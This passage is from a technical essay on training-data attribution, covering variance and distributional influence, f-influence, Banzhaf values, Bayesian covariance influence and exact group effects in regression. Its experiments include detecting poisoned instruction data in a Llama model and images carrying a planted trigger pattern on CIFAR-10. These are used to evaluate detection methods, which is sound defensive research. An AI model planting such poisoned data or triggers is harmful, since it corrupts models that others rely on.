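| Wasserstein distance | MNIST | 54% | 32.2 |
| Variance change | Concrete | 8% | 129.7 |
| Variance change | MNIST | 11% | 106.3 |

The Wasserstein ranking resembles the mean ranking, though the top two subsets often differ. The variance ranking on Concrete is almost unrelated to the mean ranking. Noise may explain part of this. With normally distributed measurements, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, so subsets with similar variances would be hard to rank reliably even by retraining.

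Only unrolled differentiation predicted the variance changes well. In these fairly short runs, influence functions could replace it for predicting the mean but not the variance, which is an important practical limit on the first theorem.

The ordinary LDS can also miss errors of scale. If a method makes every predicted shift in the mean ten times too large, its ranking of subsets stays the same. But the predicted variance change is 2 Cov(X, d) + Var(d), so multiplying d by ten multiplies the first term by ten and the second by a hundred, which can change the ranking. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that rescaling one common approximation of the Hessian left its mean score the same but slightly improved the variance and Wasserstein scores.

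They recommend the Wasserstein version as the default for benchmarks and say it takes almost no more computation than the standard score. This is true if the benchmark already trains many models per subset, but a benchmark with only one model per subset has no distribution to compare.

The Wasserstein distance also has a noise floor. It is never smaller than the difference between the two sample means, so two sets of 50 independent runs will typically be at least 0.2σ apart even if the removal has no effect.

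### The cost of a distribution

Predicting shifts saves a great deal of retraining, because the same full-data models can be reused for every removed example. The predicted mean is also less noisy than the measurements. It is the average of d, so its precision depends on how much d varies between runs, not on σ. But the method still requires several full training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used five for the diffusion models, ten for pruning, 50 for the benchmark and 500 for the leave-one-out check. Even five may be infeasible for a large language model.

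Checking a predicted change in spread takes even more runs. With n independent runs per arm and normally distributed measurements, the difference between the two standard deviations has a standard error of about σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in the standard deviation, we need n = (2.8/0.1)², or about 780 runs per arm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of the language model's loss was 0.0082, so confirming a 10% change, about 0.0008, would require training nearly 1,600 models.

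The choice of Δ depends on what the attribution is for. Mean influence suits a developer who wants to raise expected accuracy. Variance influence is more useful to someone who wants retrained models to behave consistently, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest using it to find data that would reduce a model's uncertainty. Neither variance nor Wasserstein influence is an obvious basis for paying rights holders, because a source can score highly just by making the results less predictable.

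The sign of an example's variance influence can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose that half of the runs give the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and half give it 0.2, and that removing an example raises these to 0.7 and 0.9. The gap between the runs doubles in probability, from 0.1 to 0.2, but shrinks in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, from 0.69 to 0.25.

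Changing the target also doesn't remove the ranking problem, since one example can have a larger effect than another in some runs and a smaller one in others. The distribution covers only the randomness of training on a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, removing an example can change the later training data, so *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* includes that change in the attribution target.

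## Can examples be ranked when their effects are random?

Panda and colleagues describe two harmful training examples, here called A and B. Removing A raises test accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and changes nothing in the other nine. The average gain is 0.1 points in both cases, so A and B rank equally by mean influence.

A developer who trains a single model and wants a reliable gain should remove A, because removing B will probably do nothing, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove B. The chance that at least one of n runs gains the full point from removing B is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For ten runs this is 65%, so the best run gains 0.65 points on average from removing B but only 0.1 from removing A. The right ranking therefore depends on what the developer does with the models, and no single score suits both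 developers.

### Influence as a test

Panda and colleagues' f-influence compares whole distributions instead of averages. Let P be the distribution of the measurement over runs on the full data, and Q its distribution over runs without some subset of the examples. Suppose someone sees the measurement from one model and has to decide whether its training data included the subset. The type I error rate α is the probability of concluding that the subset was missing when it was there, and the type II error rate β is the probability of failing to detect that it was removed.

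Demanding stronger evidence lowers α but raises β. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible β for each α. If the removal has no effect, one can only guess, so β = 1 − α. A lower curve means that the removal is easier to detect and the subset is more influential.

The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a single person's record from a program's output. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) requires the curve to stay above a chosen function f for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Panda and colleagues instead compute the curve for a particular dataset and subset, and add a sign for the direction of the effect.

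The simplest case is a removal that shifts the mean of a normal distribution by δ and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged. The curve is then

β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), with μ = δ/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So μ is the effect divided by the seed noise. At μ = 0.1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the removal only 6% of the time. At μ = 3, both error rates can be as low as 7%.

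Unlike variance influence, the curve is the same whether we measure a probability or its logarithm, because converting between them doesn't change how easily the models can be told apart. So the curve measures how detectable an effect is, not how large it is. If accuracy had no other seed noise, removing A would be perfectly detectable and A would count as more influential at every α, even though the person who keeps the best of many runs should still remove B.

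### Curves that cross

With realistic noise, neither example is more influential at every α. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs. The table shows how often the best test would detect each removal.

| False-alarm rate | Detects removal of A | Detects removal of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 27% | 19% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |

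A strict test can still detect the occasional gain of a full point, which is almost seven standard deviations, but it usually misses a shift of 0.1 points. A lenient test detects A's removal more often than the other removal, because removing A shifts every run. The two removals are detected equally often at a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

Dong and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to show that one trade-off curve lies on or below another everywhere exactly when some procedure, possibly random, can turn the first curve's pair of distributions into the second's. Any test for the second pair then works on the first pair too. If the curves cross, no such procedure exists in either direction. Trade-off curves therefore have only a partial order, as Su (2024) notes in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*.

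### Does training reduce the curve to one number?

Panda and colleagues argue that a total order returns because training consists of many small updates. Suppose an example's effect on update i has a normal curve with parameter μᵢ. Someone who sees the results of all k updates can combine the evidence, which gives another normal curve with

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μₖ²).

If every update has the same parameter, μ grows as the square root of k. Dong and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem. Even if the curves for single updates have other shapes, the combined curve approaches a normal one as the number of updates grows, provided each update reveals very little. Normal curves with different values of μ never cross, so μ would rank all the examples.

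However, the combined curve assumes an observer who sees the result of every update. A measurement on the finished model contains much less information, so its curve can lie anywhere above the combined one and need not be normal. Accordingly, Panda and colleagues prove only that the influence is "at most" the combined influence. Their theorem therefore ranks upper bounds, and the curves for the actual measurements can still cross.

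The bound can be much larger than the true value. Su reports privacy bounds for a logistic regression trained on MNIST with random noise added to each update. The bounds are stated in terms of ε, where changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about e^ε. After 200 passes through the data, the bound was ε = 83.83 for someone who sees every update and 7.58 for someone who sees only the final weights.

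The central limit theorem also needs randomness in each update, which private training provides by adding noise. Ordinary training adds no noise, so someone who knew the data and saw the weights after every step could usually work out which batch produced each step, and so whether that batch contained the example. The combined curve is then close to zero everywhere, so it puts no useful limit on the example's influence on the finished model.

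### Estimating μ from a single run

Measuring the curve directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without each subset. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, takes its samples from different moments of one run instead:

1. Train a model on the full data, along with a second model that starts from different random weights.
2. At each of about 100 checkpoints, draw a random batch and add the subset to it. Compute the average dot product between the gradients of these examples and the gradient of the test example. This approximates how much a step on the batch would change the test loss.
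3. Do the same for a random batch without the subset.
4. Subtract the second model's value from both results, to remove trends that the two models share.
5. Treat the two resulting lists of about 100 numbers as samples from P and Q. For each threshold, count the two kinds of error and calculate μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).
6. Report the μ that is largest in magnitude.

Panda and colleagues gave 20% of MNIST images wrong labels, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. On average, f-INE found 13.85% more of the mislabelled digits than TRAK and 3.83% more than influence functions, but only 0.05% more than TracIn. On CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as TracIn. Unlike f-INE, TracIn uses no hypothesis test, so the test seems to have contributed little to finding wrong labels.

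The test did better on the poisoned Llama data. There, f-INE's top 20% contained at least eight more of the 50 biased Biden instructions than the top 20% from LESS, which averages the gradient similarities. f-INE also did better with more checkpoints. Panda and colleagues suspect that its advantage comes from rare, extreme values that averaging hides.

The f-INE paper's main example is an instruction to write a story about Biden's childhood, paired with a subtly negative answer. It scored 2.64 with f-INE, which put it in the top 10%, but only 0.04 with LESS. f-INE compares a list of values from batches that include the instruction with a list from batches that don't. The two lists had similar means, but one had a long tail of high values. By the algorithm's definitions, that list came from the batches without the instruction. Unless the paper swapped the labels, the high score came largely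 from other examples that happened to be in those batches.

### What does the single run measure?

The definition of f-influence compares models trained with and without a subset, but f-INE never trains a model without it. Both lists come from models trained on the full data. Their values vary because the model changes during training and the batches differ, which is not the same as variation between seeds. If training can end in two kinds of model, a single run gives 100 values from only one kind, and the second run adds only one more seed. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent runs. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and try to reduce it with the subtraction in step 4.

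Taking the largest μ is a separate problem, because it makes a real difference only when the curve isn't normal, and then one number can't describe the curve. If the curve were normal, every threshold would give the same μ apart from sampling error, and a threshold near the middle would give the most precise estimate. In the table above, A has μ = 0.67 at every false-alarm rate, while B's μ rises from 0.13 at 50% to 1.1 at 1%, so taking the maximum ranks B first. The total order therefore comes from a decision to favour rare, large effects, a decision the theorem doesn't justify.

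The sign of μ can also be arbitrary. If removing an example widens the distribution without moving its mean, high thresholds give a positive μ and low thresholds give an equally large negative one. Sampling error then determines which estimate is larger in magnitude.

Taking the maximum also makes μ sensitive to noise in the tails. At a threshold above the highest value in one list, an observed error rate is exactly 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite μ, so any working version must limit these rates. Suppose we replace 0 and 1 with 0.5% and 99.5%, and compare two lists of 100 independent values from the same distribution. The five highest values all come from the same list about 6% of the time, which gives a μ of at least 0.93 in magnitude. The same can happen with the five lowest values. More than one in ten examples with no influence would therefore be scored as if their effect were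 almost as large as the seed noise.

A fair test would compare the observed maximum with the maxima that chance produces, for example by repeatedly shuffling the values between the two lists. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, address a similar problem in linear regression, where analysts search for the few data points that change a result the most. They derive the distribution of the largest influence under sampling variation alone. When the set size is fixed and the data are heavy-tailed, this distribution is also heavy-tailed, so even a very large maximum can be due to chance.

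### Averages that resist noise

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) keep the mean as the target, so they don't have to order distributions. They define v(S) as the expected accuracy over seeds, so A and B tie, and treat seed noise as an error in the estimate of v. They then look for the score whose ranking is most robust to such errors.

They compare semivalues. A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal effects, with weights that depend only on the size of the subset the example joins. The leave-one-out effect (with its sign reversed), the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all semivalues.

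Every semivalue that Wang and Jia compare ranks example i above example j if, at every subset size, adding i to subsets that contain neither gives a result at least g better on average than adding j. The safety margin is the size of the smallest error in v that could undo this order for some pair of examples. They measure an error's size as the square root of the sum of its squares over all 2ᴺ subsets.

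The difference between the scores of i and j is a weighted sum,

Σ a_S [v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j)],

over the subsets S that contain neither. The most damaging error changes v most where the weights a_S are largest. Up to a constant, the smallest error that reverses the order has size

g Σ a_S / √(Σ a_S²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when all the weights are equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. There are 2ᴺ⁻² such subsets, so the margin is g × 2^(N/2 − 1). The leave-one-out effect puts all its weight on a single S, so errors in just two values of v can reverse its ranking. The table gives the published margins in multiples of g. (The derivation omits a factor of 1/√2, which is the same for all three.)

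| Score | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 5.8 | 13 |
| Banzhaf | 16 | 512 |

Wang and Jia computed leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores for CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. If all five runs used the same random subsets, part of this agreement could come from shared sampling errors.

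### What the guarantee leaves out

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples, but so does the total noise. If each value of v has seed noise σ, the total error over 2ᴺ values is typically σ × 2^(N/2). With the missing factor included, the margin exceeds this error only if g is more than 2.8σ, and most pairs of examples are much closer than that. Independent noise affects the rankings far less than worst-case noise because it mostly cancels in an average. This cancellation explains the stable rankings better than the guarantee does.

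The guarantee also applies to exact scores, which require training a model on every subset. In practice, Wang and Jia estimate the scores much as Feldman and Zhang did, but with random subsets that include each example with probability one half. With m models, the standard error of a score is about 2s/√m, where s is the standard deviation across the models. Reliably detecting an effect of s/10 therefore takes about 3,100 training runs in all.

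A stable ranking can still be a poor guide to data quality. Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the training examples in 13 datasets and flagged the 10% with the lowest scores. On CIFAR-10, flagging by Banzhaf value caught about 22% of the wrong labels, compared with 15% for Shapley values and 9% for leave-one-out. But on a fraud-detection dataset, the rates were 65% for Shapley values and 47% for Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values did best on six of the 13 datasets.

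The guarantee also does not cover pairs of examples whose order depends on how much other data is present. One example may be more useful than another in a small training set but less useful in a large one. Their ranking then depends on the weights given to different training set sizes, even without noise.

When the noise has a known structure, another semivalue can be more robust than the Banzhaf value. Li and Yu found that some weighted Banzhaf values, in which examples join the random subsets with a probability other than one half, were sometimes more stable in their experiments. The best choice depends on how the noise varies between subsets, and estimating that variation requires repeated runs.

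The safety margin assumes that everyone agrees on the measurement. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports that when the measurement changed, Banzhaf rankings changed less than the alternatives on almost every dataset. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), however, finds that Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings for some changes of measurement. If a developer deleted the lowest-ranked 10% of the data, the choice among reasonable measurements would determine whether 2–5% of all examples were kept or deleted.

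## What does a Bayesian posterior measure instead?

Seed noise comes from the training procedure, while Bayesian uncertainty arises because many settings of the weights fit a finite dataset about equally well. A posterior distribution gives each setting a probability density, which is high where the weights fit the data well. We can then ask how a measurement's average over this distribution would change if a given example were removed from the dataset.

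### Influence as a covariance

Let φ(θ) be the prior, a density over the weights before we see any data. Suppose each loss ℓᵢ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to example i, as it is for most language models. Give each example a weight wᵢ, with 1 for normal use and 0 for removal. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to

φ(θ) e^(−Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)).

The posterior mean of the measurement is E[m] = A/B. B is the integral of this expression over all weights, and A is the same integral with m(θ) as an extra factor. Differentiating with respect to wₖ brings a factor of −ℓₖ into both integrals, so A′/B = −E[m ℓₖ] and B′/B = −E[ℓₖ]. The quotient rule then gives

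dE[m]/dwₖ = −E[m ℓₖ] + E[m] E[ℓₖ] = −Cov(ℓₖ, m).

This is the Bayesian influence function, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted to neural networks. Removing example k takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is +Cov(ℓₖ, m). If the model weights that fit k badly also tend to give a high measurement, removing k makes those model weights more probable and raises the average. The derivation needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

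Statisticians knew this formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, traces it to Gustafson's 1996 work. A related score in Giordano and Broderick (2018), *Covariance Matrices and Influence Scores for Mean Field Variational Bayes*, measures the effect of slightly changing a data point instead of removing it. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) uses weights on the data to check whether dropping a small fraction of it would reverse a conclusion, such as the sign of an average effect.

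In that literature, the posterior is the actual result of the analysis, so researchers can check the formula directly. Ohkubo and Iba (2026), in *PosCoSeA*, simulated datasets of 50, 100 and 200 observations and used a single set of posterior samples to estimate the effect of removing each observation. The estimates correlated strongly with the results of refitting the model without each observation. For a neural network, the posterior is only a stand-in for training, and its usefulness depends on how well it approximates training.

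### Four numbers and a posterior

In the one-weight model with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, the loss ½(θ − x)² is, up to a constant, the negative log probability of x under a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 6 and variance ¼. Write θ = 6 + u. The loss on x is then

½(6 − x)² + (6 − x)u + ½u².

Its covariance with θ is (6 − x) × ¼, because the u² term has no covariance with u. This equals the influence function's estimate, (6 − x)/4.

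The two methods differ when they measure the loss on a test number such as 10. The influence function gives the training number 6 no influence, because its loss has zero gradient at θ = 6. The covariance gives it 1/32. Removing any number increases the posterior variance from ¼ to ⅓, which raises the average test loss by 1/24, and 1/32 is the first-order estimate of that rise. The Bayesian score also counts how much an example narrows down the weights. Kreer and colleagues show that, for well-behaved models, the ordinary influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian score, and corrections like this one become relatively small as the dataset grows.

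The example also shows that the posterior spread is different from seed noise. If training always finds the minimum, every seed gives θ = 6, but the posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.5. A covariance computed across seeds would be zero for every number, even though removing 12 changes the result by 2. The formula works because of how the posterior depends on the losses, so we can't simply replace the posterior samples with a collection of trained models.

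### Where interactions enter

The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the first-order Bayesian score is additive over groups, like the influence function.

The next term of the Taylor expansion is different. Iba gives the second derivative of the posterior mean with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ as a third joint cumulant,

κ(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ, m) = E[(ℓᵢ − E[ℓᵢ]) (ℓⱼ − E[ℓⱼ]) (m − E[m])].

Let ℓ_S be the total loss on a group S. The effect of removing the group is then approximately

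Cov(ℓ_S, m) + ½ κ(ℓ_S, ℓ_S, m).

For a pair of examples i and j, the second term expands into ½κ(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ, m) + ½κ(ℓⱼ, ℓⱼ, m) + κ(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ, m). The first two parts correct the separate effects of i and j, and the third is their pairwise interaction. It measures how removing j changes the covariance between i's loss and the measurement. The interaction would be zero if the posterior were normal and the losses and measurement were linear in the weights.

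| Numbers removed | First order | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The second-order estimate recovers only 38% of the interaction because removing half of the data is a large change. When we remove a fraction f of the data from a mean, the first-order estimate is too small by a fraction f of the true change, and the second-order estimate by f². At f = 10%, the second-order term therefore reduces the error from 10% to 1%. *Bias correction of posterior means using MCMC outputs* (2024) continues the expansion to third order.

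We can estimate both terms from the same posterior samples, although third moments need more samples for the same precision. Estimating all pairwise interactions among 50,000 examples requires 1.25 billion cumulants for each measurement, but a group chosen in advance requires only one, because we can add up its examples' losses first. Kreer and colleagues' experiments use only the first-order score.

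One can also skip the expansion and reweight the existing samples. Removing S multiplies the posterior density by e^(ℓ_S), up to a constant, so weighting each sample by this factor gives the exact answer in the limit of many samples. But a few samples can receive nearly all the weight. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (2008) reports that for one observation in a regression, the variance of these weights was infinite because the observation's leverage, which measures how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself, was 0.5065, just above the threshold of ½. In the four-number model, removing any two numbers already makes the variance infinite.

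### Sampling near the trained weights

Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is generally infeasible. Kreer and colleagues instead sample near the trained weights θ*, from a density proportional to

e^(−Nβ L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where L is the average training loss. The localisation strength γ controls how tightly the samples stay around θ*. The inverse temperature β controls how much the data count, so Nβ acts as an effective number of examples.

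The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts at θ* and repeats the step

θ ← θ − (η/2)[Nβ ∇L_batch(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + random noise with variance η.

This is an ordinary gradient step with a pull back towards θ* and added noise. At each draw, the program records the loss on every training example being scored and on every test example. The covariances between these losses give the scores for all pairs at once. In a language model, the program can record losses token by token. In Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, the losses on "She" and "elle" were strongly correlated, as were those on "3" and "three".

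Localisation does the same job as damping. Near a minimum where the density is roughly normal, the score is proportional to

∇mᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₖ, with λ = γ/(Nβ).

For their main test on CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues set γ to 10,000 and Nβ to 200, so λ is 50. The score should therefore behave much like a plain dot product of gradients in directions where the curvature is far below 50. This is only a rough guide, because the chains were short and the practical sampler can rescale the steps for each weight.

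The attribution target depends on the settings. For a test picture of a lemon, the Bayesian score and a standard influence function assigned opposite signs to the influence of pictures of oranges. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different resolutions, since oranges could help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. They describe β and γ as ways to vary the resolution. If so, two users with different settings could disagree about whether an example helped.

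*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) creates the spread of models in another way. It continues training a finished model several times, each time randomly changing how strongly each example affects the weight updates, and then computes the covariance of the losses across the resulting models. To first order, the covariance of the weights is proportional to H⁻¹FH⁻¹, where F is the average over examples of the gradient times its transpose. If the model describes the data correctly, F equals H at the optimum and the product reduces to H⁻¹, so the covariance of the losses again matches the influence function. On CIFAR-10, DAUNCE's LDS was comparable to that of EK-FAC influence functions.

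### Accuracy and cost

EK-FAC is also the main method that Kreer and colleagues compare with the Bayesian score. It approximates the Hessian layer by layer with products of smaller matrices, which makes the inverse practical to compute. They trained a ResNet-9 with about two million weights on CIFAR-10, then retrained it from scratch on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian score's LDS matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error. It was slightly higher when the pool of training images was small and slightly lower when the pool was large. Both beat TRAK and the dot product of gradients, though TRAK used a single trained model instead of its usual average over several.

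The scores varied substantially between the five repetitions, but those for EK-FAC, the Bayesian method and the dot product rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Seed noise is another likely cause, because each subset had only one retrained model, trained for a single pass, and all the methods were scored against the same noisy results.

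The published formula for the LDS also has a problem. It correlates predictions and results across the 10,000 test images within each subset, whereas Park and colleagues correlate them across subsets for a fixed measurement. A method could score well under this formula just by predicting which test images are hard. If the experiment followed the formula, its scores are weaker evidence about the effect of removing data.

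The results were worse when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-14M (14 million weights), on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The score of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, so it is probably optimistic. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the LDS hardly depended on the settings as long as the sampler discarded its first 100 steps and the loss settled.

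The method's main advantage is speed when there are only a few queries about a large model. With 400 training passages and 18 test passages, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models compared. EK-FAC has to fit an approximate Hessian first, which took up 41 GiB of disk space for Pythia-2.8B, but it can reuse that Hessian for many queries. On the small ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

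Each posterior draw requires evaluating every example to be scored. Scoring 47,500 training images against 10,000 test images with 400 draws takes 23 million evaluations. In a conference presentation, Kreer and colleagues put the current limits at about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens.

### Scoring subsets by lost information

Instead of adding up single scores, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole subset by how much less certain a prediction becomes without it. Let f be the model's output on a test example. The information loss from removing S is the increase in the entropy of f, a measure of uncertainty. For a normal distribution, it is

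½ log[v(D∖S)/v(D)],

where v is now the posterior variance of f given the data in brackets. To compute these variances, Tailor and colleagues replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights. This gives a Gaussian process, a model in which all outputs are jointly normal and two outputs are similar to the extent that their gradients are. They also treat classification as regression, which makes the variance depend on the training inputs but not on their labels.

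In the four-number model, removing any single number raises the variance from ¼ to ⅓ and loses 0.14 nats of information (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The numbers 6 and 12 therefore get the same score, although removing 6 leaves the mean unchanged and removing 12 lowers it by 2. Removing two numbers loses 0.35 nats, more than twice 0.14, so the score includes an interaction. But the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an example pushed the answer up or down. It also doesn't show whether the example had the wrong label.

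Searching for the subset with the largest information loss takes a lot of computation because each step depends on almost the entire dataset. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on S alone. A greedy search adds one example at a time. A faster version compresses the gradients and selects the example whose gradient has the largest squared dot product with a residual, the part of the test example's gradient that the chosen examples don't yet explain.

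The residual makes the search less likely to choose near-duplicates. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), two identical training examples each have the gradient (1, 0), and a third has (0, 0.9). Ranking them separately puts the two copies first. The greedy search starts with one copy, which leaves a residual of (σ²/(1 + σ²), 1), where σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. With σ² = 0.1, the second copy scores 0.008 and the third example 0.81, so the search takes the third example. With σ² = 10, the second copy scores 0.83, so the search takes it instead.

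The score therefore protects against duplicates only when we assume low noise, while the theoretical case for replacing loss with gain assumes high noise. Tailor and colleagues prove that the two criteria agree as σ² grows. In this limit, however, the leading term of both criteria is a sum of squared similarities, one for each member of S, so the score is additive again and no longer protects against duplicates. In practice, Tailor and colleagues chose σ² by testing values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ on held-out data.

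They also state that information gain is submodular, meaning that an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains. This would guarantee that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Information gain about a single prediction isn't submodular in general. If the test gradient is (1, 0), an example with gradient (0, 1) provides no information by itself. But after an example with gradient (1, 1), it adds 0.59 nats when σ² = 0.1, because it helps separate the two components. Greedy search can therefore miss examples that are useful only together.

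The experiments are still encouraging. In one, Tailor and colleagues put a small pattern on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed their labels, so that the network mislabelled any image with the pattern. For each test image with the pattern, 50 training images were responsible for the error. The 50 images selected by information loss included, on average, a rounded 100% of these, compared with 97% for information gain, 6% for EK-FAC and 1% for TRAK. But comparing the images' representations in the network's last hidden layer found 98.5%, so a method doesn't have to be Bayesian to do well on this test. EK-FAC and TRAK probably failed because they give little credit to examples that the network already fits well, whereas the other methods' scores don't depend on how well it fits them.

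In another test, they used each method to select 500 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new network on those alone. Accuracy was 35.3% with information gain, 30.8% with random images, 23.2% with EK-FAC and 15.7% with TRAK. The older methods did worse in large part because they chose too many images of some classes. Balancing the classes helped them a lot, but information gain still gave higher accuracy.

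The removal test was closer to ordinary attribution. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, Tailor and colleagues removed up to 1,200 training images of the same class and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. Removing the images chosen by their methods changed the most predictions, though TRAK came close. For a language model on a small reasoning dataset, EK-FAC did best when they removed few examples.

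### Does the posterior predict retraining?

The main objection to these methods is that samples from a posterior around one trained network may have little in common with the models that other seeds would produce. With γ = 10,000, the pull towards θ* alone limits each weight's standard deviation to 0.01, so the samples are variations on one solution, while another seed can lead to an entirely different one.

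A full posterior could handle this better than an influence function. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between the minimum where the model labels the blurred photograph "cat" and the one where it labels it "dog", and a training example has a loss of 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If the measurement is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", its covariance with the example's loss is ½ × ½ × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.1. This is close to −0.099, the exact change in the probability of "cat" when the example is removed. A posterior that stays close to one minimum would not capture this shift, and neither does an influence function.

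Even the full posterior would predict retraining only if training reached the two minima in the same proportions as the posterior. Kreer and colleagues expect their score to predict retraining because they hypothesize that ordinary training approximates Bayesian inference. They don't compare the spread of their samples with the spread over seeds. Their retraining tests are at best indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because EK-FAC did equally well on images and better on text without sampling a posterior. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by treating models from different seeds as posterior samples, but they then have to train the models with and without each example.

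One reply is that the two spreads don't need to match. In the four-number model, they are completely different, yet the covariance gives the same estimate as the influence function, because removing an example shifts the posterior mean just as it shifts the minimum. Kreer and colleagues also defend the local version by arguing that people often want to know about one particular trained model. Its target is therefore similar to the proximal Bregman response function, and it can likewise miss what an example contributed earlier in training.

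The local posterior also changes during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it to test whether rewriting the responses in influential training examples couples their loss more strongly to a target loss. Because each checkpoint has its own posterior, the paper compares the original and rewritten responses only within a checkpoint, using the same samples for both, and then checks whether the difference persists over training.

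## Why does a group's effect differ from the sum of its members' effects?

A linear regression has no seed noise, because each dataset has only one best fit. Even so, the effects of removing training examples one at a time generally don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Linear regression has an exact formula for the group effect, which shows where the difference comes from.

### An exact formula for linear regression

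Each training example has a vector of input features xᵢ and a numerical label yᵢ. The model predicts xᵢᵀθ, and least squares picks the weights θ with the smallest sum of squared errors. Let X be the matrix with the vectors xᵢ as its rows, and let the measurement be the prediction for a test input. For training examples i and j, define

hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ.

The quantity hᵢⱼ is how much the prediction for example i rises if we raise the label of example j by 1 and refit the model. An example's leverage, hᵢᵢ, is the effect of its label on its own prediction, and it lies between 0 and 1. When i and j are different examples, hᵢⱼ is their cross-leverage. Let aᵢ be how much the test prediction rises if we raise the label of i by 1 and refit.

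Now remove a group S. Let rᵢ be the original prediction for example i minus its label, and let M be the group's leverage matrix, which contains hᵢⱼ for every pair of members. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact effect as

v(D∖S) − v(D) = a_Sᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r_S,

where a_S and r_S list the values of aᵢ and rᵢ for the group. To derive it, take a Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature. On a quadratic loss, one such step lands exactly on the new minimum. The relevant curvature is that of the remaining data, XᵀX − X_SᵀX_S, and a standard matrix identity converts its inverse into the smaller one above.

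The influence function uses the curvature of the full dataset instead, which amounts to replacing (I − M)⁻¹ with I. Its estimate is therefore the sum of aᵢrᵢ over the group. The exact inverse equals the infinite series I + M + M² + …, so the influence function keeps only its first term.

Suppose the group consists of two identical examples, each with leverage 0.3 and residual r. Their cross-leverage is then also 0.3. The table gives the effect of removing them, in units of the first-order effect of one example.

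| Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate for the pair | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Sum of the two separate removals | 1/(1 − 0.3) + 1/(1 − 0.3) = 2.86 |
| Joint removal | 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 |

The increase from 2 to 2.86 comes from each example's own leverage. Removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, so the fit moves more than the first-order estimate predicts. The increase from 2.86 to 5 comes from the interaction between the two copies. If we remove only one, the other still limits how far the fit moves. Removing the first copy changes the prediction by 1.43, and removing the second changes it by a further 3.57.

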